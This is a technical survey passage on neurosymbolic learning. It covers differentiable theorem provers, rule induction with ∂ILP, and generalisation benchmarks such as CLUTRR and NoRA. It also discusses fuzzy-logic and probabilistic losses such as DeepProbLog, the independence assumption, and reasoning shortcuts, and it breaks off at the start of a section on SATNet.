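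A system could make predictions this good without learning the rule. For example, it could ignore B and treat A as a synonym for C. It would then give every test fact a high score, because each one concerns someone who has both A and B. A quarter of the people with A lack C, compared with half of the people without A, so only a third of those who lack C have A. A test fact would therefore score higher than two thirds of the false facts and tie with the rest, which gives a ROC-AUC of about 0.83, close to the NTP's 0.81. De Jong and Sha likewise suggest that the NTP was matching properties directly instead of applying a rule.

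Trainable provers can fail to learn a rule because only the best-scoring proof receives a gradient. If a direct match initially scores higher than the proof that uses a blank rule, training widens the gap and leaves the rule unchanged. De Jong and Sha call this winner-takes-all, and the effect explains why the result depends on the random starting vectors.

Two experiments support the diagnosis. In the first, the scores of the correct rule and the direct match had a correlation of −0.85 at the end of training, so when one was high the other was usually low. In the other, de Jong and Sha moved the vectors of the most promising blank rule closer to the right answer before training. Cutting the distance by a quarter raised recovery of two-condition rules from 0% to 40%, and halving it raised recovery to 90%. The NTP could therefore represent and keep the rule, but seldom reached it from a random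 start.

The remedy was to spread the gradient over several proofs, but it worked only when de Jong and Sha combined two methods. Training on the two highest-scoring proofs recovered 14% of two-condition rules about single individuals, as did training on the best proof of each broad type. Combining the two recovered 92%. For three-condition rules, they needed the top three proofs of each type to reach 64%. Recovery of two-condition rules fell to 47% when the data contained a second planted rule, and to 34% when the planted rule held only 70% of the time.

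Even the repaired NTP had a lot of help in this test, since it had the correct template and only five properties to choose from. The test also required applying the rule just once, so it only tests whether a prover finds a rule, which it must do before it can use the rule many times in a row.

### Learning from small examples

∂ILP, which chooses among rules written out in advance, was tested on 20 small tasks in arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs, many of which need a recursive rule. It solved all 20, each within 24 hours. Metagol, a conventional rule-learning program that doesn't use gradient descent, solved 17 and got stuck in infinite loops on the others.

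The most instructive task was to learn which numbers are divisible by three, from the numbers 0 to 6 alone. With readable names for the relations it invented, one of ∂ILP's solutions was:

- fizz(X) if zero(X)
- fizz(X) if fizz(Y) and plusThree(Y, X)
- plusThree(X, Y) if next(X, Z) and plusTwo(Z, Y)
- plusTwo(X, Y) if next(X, Z) and next(Z, Y)

The rules ∂ILP learned are correct for every number, however large. An ordinary neural network trained on the numbers from 100 to 1,024 failed on the numbers below 100 in every run. ∂ILP generalises here because its rules cannot mention particular numbers.

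But the system found such rules only some of the time. Its designers ran each task 200 times with different starting weights and counted the runs with almost no error on unseen data. Eleven tasks succeeded every time, including the recursive task of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. Divisibility by three succeeded in 10% of runs and divisibility by five in 14%. The designers regard this as a minor problem because one can train many times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. If each run has a 10% chance of success, the chance that 100 runs all fail is about 1 in 38,000. Repeated training works for tiny problems, but it multiplies the computation needed by a method that already uses a great deal of memory.

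∂ILP also tolerated mislabeled training examples in tests on six tasks. With 10% of the labels swapped, the mean squared error on test data was zero to three decimal places on four tasks, and 0.005 and 0.065 on the other two. With 20% swapped, the error rose to 0.117 on the predecessor task but was still below 0.01 on two tasks. A conventional rule learner requires its rules to fit every example, so a single wrong label can rule out the correct solution.

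Another way to make a system independent of problem size is to give up explicit rules but keep the structure of logic. *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) builds a network from small modules that handle properties, relations and quantifiers such as "for all" and "there exists". The same modules apply to every object, so a longer list needs no new parameters. After training on small cases, the network generalised perfectly to larger ones on several tasks, including sorting lists, finding shortest paths and stacking blocks. What it learns is stored in the modules' weights, so its rules are harder to read than ∂ILP's.

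Both systems have much of the generality built in. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, cite Neural Logic Machines as encouraging evidence from structured settings. They say researchers still need to test the broader hypothesis that explicit rules and reusable parts help with unfamiliar combinations. They add that any benefit depends on whether the built-in knowledge is valid in the new setting.

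### Longer chains of family relations

CLUTRR, a benchmark of family relations, is a harder test of generalisation to longer problems, with chains of up to ten facts. Every network in the original 2019 experiments lost accuracy as the chains got longer.

Minervini and colleagues gave their CTPs the facts as a graph, so the CTPs didn't have to read the stories. They trained on chains of two and three facts, or two to four, and compared the results with those of about eight standard networks over ten random seeds. To be fair to the standard networks, they chose each one's settings twice, once for accuracy on chains of three and once on chains of nine. The second choice gave the networks an advantage, since nobody can tune settings on problems they haven't seen. Most networks still handled only slightly longer chains before their accuracy fell quickly.

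The CTPs did not show this decline. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the first methods to reach near-perfect accuracy on CLUTRR. They also learned sensible rules, for example that the child of a child is a grandchild and that the parent of a spouse is an in-law.

How a prover selects rules affected training as well as speed. CTPs with five rule generators reached almost perfect training accuracy in fewer than 300 steps. Greedy NTPs, which keep 32 rules and consider only the few that best match each goal, never reached that accuracy, even after careful tuning. Minervini and colleagues suspect that the hard cut-off is the cause, because gradient descent learns poorly through all-or-nothing choices. If so, this resembles the winner-takes-all problem, since rules that aren't selected get no chance to improve.

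The LSTM, a standard recurrent network that reads its input item by item and keeps a running memory, came surprisingly close to the CTPs even though it has no unification, rules or proof search. On chains of nine, the gap between the LSTM and the CTPs was significant only at the 0.01 level, compared with 0.0001 for the other networks.

Li and Minervini (2022), in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories Assessing Systematic Generalisation in Neural Models*, wrote each family graph as a sequence of facts and trained models on chains of two to four. On chains of ten, three recurrent networks scored 87% (LSTM), 91% (plain) and 92% (GRU). The best graph network scored 62%, and a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, scored 15%. The plain recurrent network and the GRU had not stood out in the CTP experiments, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the set-up.

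The order of the facts probably explains much of this success. If a story lists its facts in the order of the chain, a network can keep a running answer as it reads. After "father" and then "father" it holds "grandfather", and it updates that answer when it reads "daughter". It needs to learn only how two relations combine, because it does not have to search for the next fact. Li and Minervini found that the recurrent networks were very sensitive to the order of the facts, which fits this explanation. These networks also did worse than graph networks when stories contained irrelevant facts, and sometimes failed completely. A network can therefore generalise well to longer clean chains on CLUTRR without being a prover, using a method that breaks down when the facts are shuffled.

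### When the answer lies off the path

The CTP's success depends on the same feature of the benchmark, which is that merging neighbouring relations along a single path always gives the answer. Das and colleagues point out that many of the most successful systems have this assumption built in. Their benchmark, NoRA, includes problems where it fails. In one, Ann is Todd's maternal aunt, but proving it requires facts about Wes, who is not on any path between them.

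An example from the same work shows how this can happen. John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. The question is how Mary is related to Rome. The only certain path runs from Mary through John, but it doesn't settle this, because grown-up children often live elsewhere. But under NoRA's rules, anyone with a schoolmate is under age, and under-age children live where their parents live, so Mary lives in Rome. The proof uses the fact about Eve, who is on no path from Mary to Rome. A rule template of the form "#1(X, Y) if #2(X, Z) and #3(Z, Y)", like the one in the simplest CTP, cannot use such a fact.

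NoRA also allows several relations between the same two people and includes ambiguous facts. In the story, Mary's colleague Bob lives in either Paris or Rome. Since the rules put colleagues in the same place, Bob must live in Rome. The systems must learn all such rules from examples.

Das and colleagues measure the difficulty of each problem in four ways:

- Depth is the number of inference steps in the proof.
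- Width measures ambiguity, by counting the different proofs needed to cover all the possible readings of a story.
- Backtrack load is the number of inference steps divided by the number of individuals involved. It is always below 1 for a simple path and rises when a proof goes back and forth over the same people.
- The off-path count is the number of facts in the proof that lie on no path between the two individuals in the question.

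Training problems have a depth of at most 6, a width of at most 5, a backtrack load of at most 1.5 and at most 2 off-path facts. Each harder test set exceeds one of these limits. An answer counts as correct only if it contains exactly the right set of relations.

The tests cover newer designs instead of CTPs, which are too slow for NoRA's many rules and cannot handle constraints, such as nobody living in two places. Edge transformers keep a vector for every pair of individuals and update it by combining pairs that share a third individual, so their design does not limit them to paths. EpiGNNs are graph networks that can combine the conclusions of several paths, and NBFNet is a graph network for filling gaps in databases. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

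| | Problems like those in training | Depth above 6 | Backtrack load above 1.5 | 3 or more off-path facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge transformer, one relation per pair | 88.5 | 74.1 | 24.5 | 6.0 |
| Edge transformer, relations averaged | 90.0 | 49.3 | 78.5 | 3.7 |
| EpiGNN, best overall variant | 52.0 | 60.4 | 15.6 | 0.9 |
| NBFNet | 57.6 | 53.1 | 15.3 | 0.9 |

No system could generalize from problems with two off-path facts to problems with three. The better scores on deeper problems are partly misleading, because Das and colleagues sampled problems at random, and random deep problems tend to be easier in other ways, such as having few off-path facts. When they held backtrack load and width constant, the accuracy of the edge transformer with averaged relations fell from above 80% at depth 4 to between 20% and 60% at depth 6, even though depth 6 is within the training range.

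The 78.5% score for backtracking is also suspect. On a version without ambiguous facts, which ought to be easier, the same system scored 5.6%. Further analysis showed that the systems solved most ambiguous problems through shortcuts, without working through the possibilities.

The same failures could occur if the harder problems contained something that no training example had shown. Das and colleagues therefore built a second version, NoRA v1.1, in which every test problem is a combination of training problems. They delete a given fact from one training story and insert another story that proves it. A system that had learned the parts and how to combine them could solve every test problem. The systems still failed on off-path reasoning. Most also struggled with it in HetioNet, a dataset about diseases, genes and drugs, though the EpiGNN did better than the edge transformers there. Even o3,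 an OpenAI language model from 2025, solved none of the problems with three off-path facts and a depth of 7, although its instructions contained all the rules.

The drop from CLUTRR to NoRA shows that much of the earlier success depended on the systems' design matching the shape of the problem. The systems did generalise to longer paths, applying learned combinations many more times than in training, but this ability does not carry over to proofs of a different shape.

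### An exact solution that training does not find

A network might fail on long problems because it cannot represent the right rules, or because training does not lead it to them. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (Mejri, 2026) is a theoretical paper that separates these explanations for a simple kind of logic, in which each rule has one or more conditions, a single conclusion and no variables. Each statement, such as "John lives in Rome", is one indivisible symbol with a truth value between 0 and 1. Mejri's system, LatentGamma, performs forward chaining on these values using only smooth operations.

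For a rule with two conditions, the system works roughly as follows:

1. It adds up the truth values of the two conditions and subtracts 1.5.
2. It multiplies the result by 10 and applies the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If both conditions are true, the result is 0.993. If only one is true, it is 0.007.
3. It adds up the results of all rules with the same conclusion and compares the total with a threshold.
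4. It moves the conclusion's truth value towards 1, by a large step if the total is above the threshold and by a tiny one if it is below.

Repeating these steps extends the deduction along the chain. Training can adjust each rule's conditions and conclusions, and how sharp the thresholds are.

Mejri proves that for every such list of rules there are parameter values, which can be written down directly, that make the system derive exactly the right conclusions from any starting facts. The guarantee holds only for a limited number of steps, because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so false statements gain a little truth at each step and would eventually count as true. But the limit is at least 360,000 steps if no more than ten rules share a conclusion, and a deduction never needs more steps than there are statements. Mejri checked the construction on four rule lists with 33 to 504 statements,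 using 500 random sets of starting facts for each. All 2,000 results were correct, after at most 32 steps.

For rules without variables, a smooth system can reason correctly over very long chains, and the right parameters are known in advance. But when Mejri trained the system on examples with ordinary loss functions, gradient descent settled on parameters far from the exact ones. The learned weights did not pick out the conditions of the individual rules. Accuracy on out-of-distribution problems could still be substantial, which suggests to Mejri that the system spreads its knowledge of the rules over many weights. It is still unknown what such a solution computes and when it would fail.

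In de Jong and Sha's experiments, by contrast, a small change to the loss was enough to recover most planted rules. The NTP there was given blank rules with the right number of conditions and had to learn only their contents. LatentGamma has to learn from the examples both how many conditions each rule has and what they are. Mejri suggests starting training with soft thresholds and sharpening them gradually, so that the system can change its rules easily at first and settle on definite ones later. Nobody yet knows whether this would lead gradient descent to the exact solution, and the theorem does not extend to rules with variables, which even the grandfather rule needs.

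## How can known rules train a neural network?

The provers described so far had to learn their rules. In many tasks people already know the rules, and the hard part is perception. The rules of addition are known, for example, but nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a handwritten 7. Known rules can replace some of the training labels. If a network reads two images as 3 and 5 but the digits' true sum is 9, at least one reading is wrong, and the correct digits must add up to 9.

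Training a network on a rule by gradient descent requires a smooth measure of how badly the network's outputs break the rule. Fuzzy logic and probability theory each provide a way to define this measure.

### Rules that are partly true

Fuzzy logic, like ∂ILP, uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The network supplies the truth values of simple statements, and arithmetic formulas replace "and", "or" and "if". Logic Tensor Networks (2016) and several related systems work this way. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) groups all these systems together as differentiable fuzzy logics to compare their formulas.

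In one of their examples, a network is given an image with two objects. It assigns 0.9 to "the first is a chair", 0.95 to "the second is part of the first", 0.5 to "the second is a cushion" and 0.1 to "the second is an armrest". A rule states that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. If "and" is multiplication and "not" is 1 minus the value, the rule is false to the degree 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.385, so its truth is 0.615. A small increase in the cushion value raises the rule's truth by 0.77 times as much, while the same increase in the armrest value raises it by 0.43 times as much. Training therefore raises the cushion value, although nobody labelled the object. It also slightly lowers the chair value, because the rule doesn't apply to parts of other things.

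### Three versions of "if"

Most background knowledge takes the form "if a, then b", and fuzzy logic has many formulas for it. Suppose the rule is that ravens are black, and the network gives an object 0.9 for being a raven (a) and 0.2 for being black (b). Three common formulas give these results:

| Version | Formula | Truth at a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | Gradient for b | Gradient for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
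| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | 0.28 | a = 0.9 | b − 1 = −0.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + b, but at most 1 | 0.3 | 1 | −1 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

In Reichenbach's formula, the gradient with respect to b is a, because b appears only in the term ab. The gradient with respect to a is b − 1, which comes from the terms −a and ab. In Łukasiewicz's formula, the gradients are −1 for a and 1 for b until the truth reaches 1, where both become 0. In Gödel's formula, a only determines which case applies. Here a is larger than b, so the truth is b, and the gradients are 0 for a and 1 for b.

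Training raises the rule's truth value, so all three versions increase the network's confidence that the object is black. Reichenbach's and Łukasiewicz's also reduce its confidence that the object is a raven. This is logically sound, since a rule about ravens holds for anything that isn't one, but the network can then satisfy a rule by predicting that its condition is false.

Suppose that training could adjust a and b directly, in very small steps. Under Reichenbach's formula, b would reach 1 while a fell to 0.41. If a had started at 0.8 and b at 0.1, a would have reached 0 first, with b at 0.59, and the network would have satisfied the rule by assigning no truth to the claim that the object is a raven. Under Łukasiewicz's formula, a and b would meet at 0.55. The rule would then count as completely true, so learning would stop with both values still near 0.5. Under Gödel's formula, a would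 stay at 0.9 and b would rise to 0.9.

Van Krieken and colleagues argue that denying the condition is usually the right correction. Most things that aren't black aren't ravens, so a network that reports a red raven has more likely misjudged the raven than the colour. Gödel's version looks the safest, but it can never make that correction. Even if the network gives 0.1 for raven and 0 for black, Gödel's formula pushes at full strength towards black.

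They tested the formulas on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the images. The rules connected digits with a relation "same". One rule, for instance, was that two zeros are the same digit. Training on the labelled images alone gave 95.2% accuracy. Because they knew the true labels of all the images, they could also check how much of each gradient pushed the network in the right direction.

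| Version | Accuracy | Share of gradient on conclusions | Correct share, conclusions | Correct share, conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 9% | 73% | 98% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| Gödel | 90.5% | 100% | 5% | none |

The network did worse with Gödel's formula than with no rules. The high scores for conditions are less impressive than they look, because two random images almost never both show a zero. Always pushing the condition toward false would therefore be right about 99% of the time, while random pushes on conclusions would be right about 10% of the time. Only Reichenbach's formula clearly beat chance, and it did so only on conclusions, which accounted for 9% of its gradient.

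The formula for "for all" mattered even more than the one for "if". A strict Łukasiewicz version adds up how far each case falls short of 1 and gives the rule a truth of 0 once the total exceeds 1. Ten cases at 0.85 each fall short by 1.5 in total, so they give the network no gradient to learn from. For ten random truth values, the chance of any gradient is 1 in 3.6 million. Taking the minimum, as the NTP does for the steps of a proof, sends the whole gradient to the worst case, which may be a real exception such as a raven covered in red paint. Adding up the logarithms of the truth values worked best, and it amounts to the usual loss for training classifiers.

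The best combination reached 98.0%, but it mixed formulas from different fuzzy logics, so statements that are equivalent in ordinary logic no longer had the same truth value. Specialised methods for learning from few labels reached 98.9% with 100 labelled images. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) repeats the conclusion that some of the most popular formulas work poorly with gradient descent, and calls for a proper experimental comparison of ways to add background knowledge through logic.

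### Learning digits from their sums

Fuzzy truth values also differ from probabilities. If a network gives "raven" a value of 0.5, the product formulas give "raven or not raven" a truth of only 0.75, although it can't be false. The probabilistic approach avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the possible cases in which the statement holds.

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) built this idea into a logic programming language. In its main example, the program's one rule is that two images add up to Z if the first shows a digit A, the second shows a digit B, and A + B = Z. A neural network gives the probability of each digit in each image. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits, but not the individual digits.

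Suppose the network thinks that the first image shows a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 2 with probability 0.4, and gives 0.5 to each for the second image. If the true sum is 3, two readings fit:

- 1 and 2, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- 2 and 1, with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The probability of the correct sum is therefore 0.5, and the loss is −log(0.5) = 0.69. To find the gradient for the second image, let q be the network's probability that it shows a 2, which leaves 1 − q for a 1. The probability of the correct sum is then 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. This has a slope of 0.2 and a current value of 0.5, so the gradient of the loss is −0.2/0.5 = −0.4. Training therefore raises q. The first image receives no gradient yet, because while q is 0.5, a sum of 3 has probability 0.5 whatever the first image shows. Once q exceeds 0.5, training also raises the probability that the first image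 shows a 1, and the two guesses strengthen each other.

For larger programs, DeepProbLog turns the question into a logical formula and compiles it into a decision diagram, a graph of additions and multiplications. Each node of the diagram holds a probability and its gradient. Backpropagation needs only the gradients at the bottom, one for each output of the neural network, to adjust the network's parameters.

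In Manhaeve and colleagues' experiments, DeepProbLog learned to add digits faster and more accurately than an ordinary image network that chose directly among the 19 possible sums. After training only on single-digit sums, it could also add three-digit numbers, which the ordinary network couldn't do. It was somewhat less accurate on these longer sums because it had to read six digits correctly, and a network that reads 99% of digits correctly gets all six right about 94% of the time.

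Sorting gave a similar result. The program contained the whole sorting procedure except the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers, which the network had to learn. After training on lists of two to six numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 perfectly. Differentiable Forth, an earlier system that uses neural networks to fill gaps in a program, scored 21% on lists of 64 after training on lists of four. DeepProbLog generalised to longer lists because a person had written the sorting procedure, and the network learned only to compare two numbers.

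Semantic loss, another method from 2018, applies the same calculation to a constraint instead of a program. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the constraint. Researchers often add it to the ordinary loss when they have many unlabelled examples, because checking a constraint doesn't require labels.

### Why exact probabilities are expensive

The calculation behind both methods is weighted model counting. It goes through every possible world, meaning every assignment of true or false to the basic statements, and adds up the probabilities of the worlds that satisfy the rule:

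probability of the rule = sum of P(world) over all worlds in which the rule holds

Describing two digits takes 20 basic statements, such as "the first digit is 7", so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible worlds. Only 100 of them assign exactly one digit to each image, and four of those give a sum of 3. Two three-digit numbers have a million possible readings, and adding a digit to each number multiplies that by 100. In general, weighted model counting is #P-hard, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

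Compiling the rule into a diagram avoids much of the repeated work, and evaluating the diagram takes time proportional to its size. But the diagram can be exponentially large. In the sorting task, DeepProbLog's training time rose from 11 seconds for lists of two numbers to 245 seconds for lists of six.

Marra and colleagues list several ways to reduce the cost:

- Sampling considers only some of the worlds that fit the answer and corrects for the rest by reweighting.
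- Interruptible methods keep a lower and an upper bound on the probability and stop when the two are close enough. In the digit example, checking only the worlds where the first digit is 1 shows that the probability of a sum of 3 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, because the worlds where it is 2 could add anything from 0 to 0.4.
- Reorganised diagrams make better use of graphics processors, though this doesn't shrink the underlying problem.
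- A second neural network can learn to predict the result of the count, which makes repeated questions cheap but adds errors of its own.

The reasoning program doesn't have to be differentiable either. In EM-NeSy (2026), any solver can compute how likely each reading is given the sum, and these probabilities serve as labels for the network. In the example, a sum of 3 makes "1 and 2" 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% likely, so the second image is labeled a 2 with probability 0.6. If the probabilities are exact, this gives the same gradient as differentiating through the logic.

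### What separate probabilities cannot express

Multiplying the probabilities for the two images in the digit example assumes that the readings are independent. Most probabilistic systems assume this because the network then needs only one probability for each basic statement instead of one for each world.

The drawback appears when the sum is known to be 3 but the network can't tell the digits apart. It should then give "1 and 2" and "2 and 1" a probability of 0.5 each, but two separate distributions, one for each image, cannot express this. If each image has probability 0.5 of being a 1 and 0.5 of being a 2, then "1 and 1" and "2 and 2" each have probability 0.25, and the sum is 3 only half the time. The network can rule out both wrong pairs only by giving one of the correct pairs a probability of 1.

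van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved a general version of this. An independent network can satisfy a rule with certainty only by fixing the values of enough statements to guarantee the rule on their own. Their example is a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. An independent network has to be certain that the red light is off or certain that the green one is, even if nothing in the image shows which.

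They also proved that the best solutions are often disconnected, so training can't move gradually from one to another without increasing the loss. In the digit example, any path from "1 and 2" to "2 and 1" must pass through a point where the sum is 3 with probability 0.5 or less. Training on that example alone therefore can't correct a network that has settled on the wrong pair.

### Does independence harm learning in practice?

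Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attributed the overconfidence instead to the 2024 analysis's use of only examples that satisfy the rule. They represented the two lamps of each traffic light with MNIST images, 1 for on and 0 for off, and included examples in which both were on. The independent network then learned to read all the digits almost perfectly. When they removed the examples that broke the rule, it reported both lamps as off whatever the images showed.

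They also trained a network that gave one probability to each of the four combinations, and so did not assume independence, but it did worse. Whichever of the three permitted combinations started out most probable ended up with most of the probability for every permitted input, another case of winner-takes-all.

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) replied that the traffic-light task settles the ambiguity by itself. If an example breaks the rule, both images must show a 1, so the example in effect labels them, and the network can then work out what a 0 looks like. The paper therefore uses a task called XOR, where the label shows only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right. Out of 20 independent networks, all learned to predict the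 labels, and 11 learned the swapped digits with high confidence. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls such wrong readings reasoning shortcuts.

The XOR examples don't distinguish the two readings, so a network can at best be unsure which is right. The reply compared networks on both tasks. Joint networks assign a probability to each combination of digits, while autoregressive networks predict the second digit using their own guess for the first. Some were trained with the semantic loss, others with a loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over all the combinations that fit the label. All the networks in the table predicted more than 99.7% of the labels correctly. Calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

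| Network | Loss | Digits read correctly, traffic lights | Calibration error, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Semantic | 99.9% | 55 points |
| Joint | Semantic | 69.3% | 45 points |
| Joint | Even spread | 75.7% | 7 points |
| Autoregressive | Semantic | 99.9% | 55 points |
| Autoregressive | Even spread | 88.8% | 10 points |

The autoregressive network does not assume independence, but with the semantic loss it was just as overconfident as the independent network. The even-spread loss fixed the overconfidence but made the network worse at reading digits when the task contained enough information to identify them. No combination of network and loss was best on both tasks. These results suggest that assuming independence does little harm if other examples resolve the ambiguity, but that otherwise the network's predictions don't reflect it.

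The two sides also disagree about what counts as independent. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires note that DeepProbLog can represent any distribution, because its independent choices can feed into rules. For a sum of 3, the program could flip a hidden coin and read the images as "1 and 2" on heads and "2 and 1" on tails. The 2025 reply accepts this but says it requires adding to the program, and that researchers who test on shared benchmarks leave the program as it is. Marra and colleagues likewise call independence a modelling choice, and say the results about overconfidence apply only to systems that make that choice.

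### Networks that let the symbols depend on each other

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, keep the convenience of independence but apply it only one step at a time. Their system starts with all symbols hidden and reveals them gradually, predicting the hidden ones from the image and from those already revealed. For a sum of 3, it might reveal the first digit as a 1 or a 2 with equal probability. It then knows which digit it chose, and can give the matching second digit with certainty. Within each step the predictions are independent, so existing methods for weighted model counting still work, while the whole sequence can express "either 1 and 2, or 2 and 1".

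They tested the system on two kinds of problem. In the first, a network reads the cost of crossing each square of a map from an image, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route. In the second, the system makes driving decisions that follow traffic rules. It was more accurate than earlier systems of its kind, and its confidence closely matched its accuracy. Training requires sampling symbols that fit the known answer, which is NP-hard in general, so the system has to approximate.

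Other systems learn directly which symbols depend on each other. In 2026 work on protein design, a network learns how strongly each pair of positions in a protein influences each other's amino acids. Computing the probability of a whole protein would mean comparing it with every other possible sequence. Training instead uses the probability of each amino acid given all the others, which requires comparing only the alternatives at one position. According to Marra and colleagues, this makes it possible to train on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids, far more than exact counting can handle. After training, an exact solver searches for the best complete sequence that meets the designer's constraints.

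## Does satisfying the rules mean the right concepts were learned?

A network can satisfy every given rule and get every training label right while misreading its input, as the networks that swapped 0 and 1 in the XOR task did. This kind of wrong grounding (the link from an image to the symbol it stands for) is called a reasoning shortcut.

### A network that adds correctly and misreads every digit

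Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from 1 to 4, and its only training signal is the sum of two digits, as in digit addition with DeepProbLog. The network reads each image separately. The training set has thousands of images but only two combinations, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, and both have the label 5.

Suppose the network reads every 1 as 2, every 2 as 1, every 3 as 4 and every 4 as 3. It reads the pair 1 and 4 as 2 and 3, and the pair 2 and 3 as 1 and 4, so both sums are still 5. The network matches every training label while misreading every digit. Given a 1 and a 3, it reads 2 and 4 and answers 6 instead of 4.

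The training loss is the same for this network as for one that reads the digits correctly, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor either one. More images of the same two combinations don't help, and a held-out test that contains only those combinations won't reveal the error. Testing on new combinations can miss it too. The network reads 1 and 2 as 2 and 1, which still add up to 3, and it gets four of the six pairs of different digits right.

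In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. But if engineers reuse it in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and keep going. The system's explanations are also wrong, because it reports a red light when someone is crossing the road. The confusion does no harm to a user who only needs the stop-or-go decision under the original rule.

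### Counting the wrong readings

The digit example is small enough to count every shortcut. Each of the four digits has four possible readings, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways to read them all. The reading of 1 can be anything, but it fixes the reading of 4, because the two must add up to 5. In the same way, the reading of 2 fixes the reading of 3. So 4 × 4 = 16 ways fit the training labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. The general formula that Marconato and colleagues present does the same count:

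number of shortcuts = number of readings that give the correct label for every training combination − 1

The formula covers readings that always turn the same true symbols into the same predicted ones. Four things determine the count:

- The rules matter because some labels say more than others. Suppose a network looks at two yes-or-no facts together and the label says whether at least one is true. Three combinations share the label "yes", and the network can read each of them as any of the three, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings that fit and 26 shortcuts. If the label were different for every combination, there would be none.
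- The training data matters because every new combination is another condition that a reading has to meet.
- An extra term in the loss can rule out some readings. If the network must also redraw each image from its symbol, it can't read two different digits as the same one. In the digit example this leaves 8 of the 16 readings.
- The network's design limits which readings it can learn. In XOR, a network that looks at both images together has 15 shortcuts, while one that reads each image separately has only the swap of 0 and 1.

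The table shows how the count falls in the digit example as training covers more combinations. A one-to-one reading gives different digits different symbols.

| Combinations in training | Readings that fit | One-to-one readings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 16 | 8 |
| Also 1 with 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Also 1 with 2 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the pair 1 and 3 rules out the swap described above, but a network that reads 1 as 3, 3 as 1, 2 as 4 and 4 as 2 still gets all three sums right.

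If the count is zero, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts. This guarantee assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the system can't become more certain of a label by spreading its probability over concept combinations that give different labels. DeepProbLog meets this last condition. If the count isn't zero, the network can learn the wrong concepts even with unlimited data from the same combinations.

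Ordinary digit addition has no shortcuts when training covers all pairs and the network reads the images separately. Pairs of the same digit are enough to rule them out, because two images of a 3 have the label 6, and only 3 gives 6 when doubled. Such pairs don't rule out shortcuts in XOR, because 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 have the same label. For tasks like addition, the share of wrong sums also limits the share of misread digits during learning. When the share of wrong sums falls by a factor of 100, this limit falls by a factor of only about 10, so the digits can remain less reliable than the sums suggest.

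### Shortcuts as symmetries

The rules allow a shortcut when they still hold after some of the symbols change places. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) develops this idea for one-to-one readings, using a graph with a point for each digit and a line between digits that appear in the same constraint. In the digit example, 1 is connected to 4 and 2 to 3, but nothing connects the two pairs, so the readings of one pair can change without affecting the other pair's sum.

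Takemura and colleagues prove that a set of constraints has no shortcuts only if swapping two symbols never turns one valid reading into another. They also show that this condition isn't sufficient, even when the graph is connected. In the second row of the table, for example, the pairs 1 with 4, 2 with 3 and 1 with 3 connect all the digits, but two one-to-one readings remain. No single swap turns one into the other, but swapping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 at the same time does.

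Checking for shortcuts therefore requires searching through whole readings. Their program uses a solver to look for a reading that satisfies the constraints but differs from the intended one. If the solver finds one, the program adds a constraint that excludes it and searches again, for at most as many rounds as there are shortcuts. The program can run before anyone trains a network. In the worst case, deciding whether a shortcut exists is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, and counting shortcuts is #P-complete, like the counting problem behind probabilistic logic.

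A few labels for individual images can also break the symmetry. In the example, labelling the digit 1 fixes 1 and 4 and leaves two one-to-one readings. Labelling the digit 2 as well leaves only the correct one. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of valid readings.

### SATNet and the leaked labels

In *SATNet*, Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) attempted something harder, learning the rules and the digits together. They built a network layer that solves a smooth approximation of a logical satisfiability problem. The layer starts without rules and adjusts its constraints by gradient descent on solved examples. After training on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles, it solved 98.3% of 1,000 others when the digits were given as symbols.

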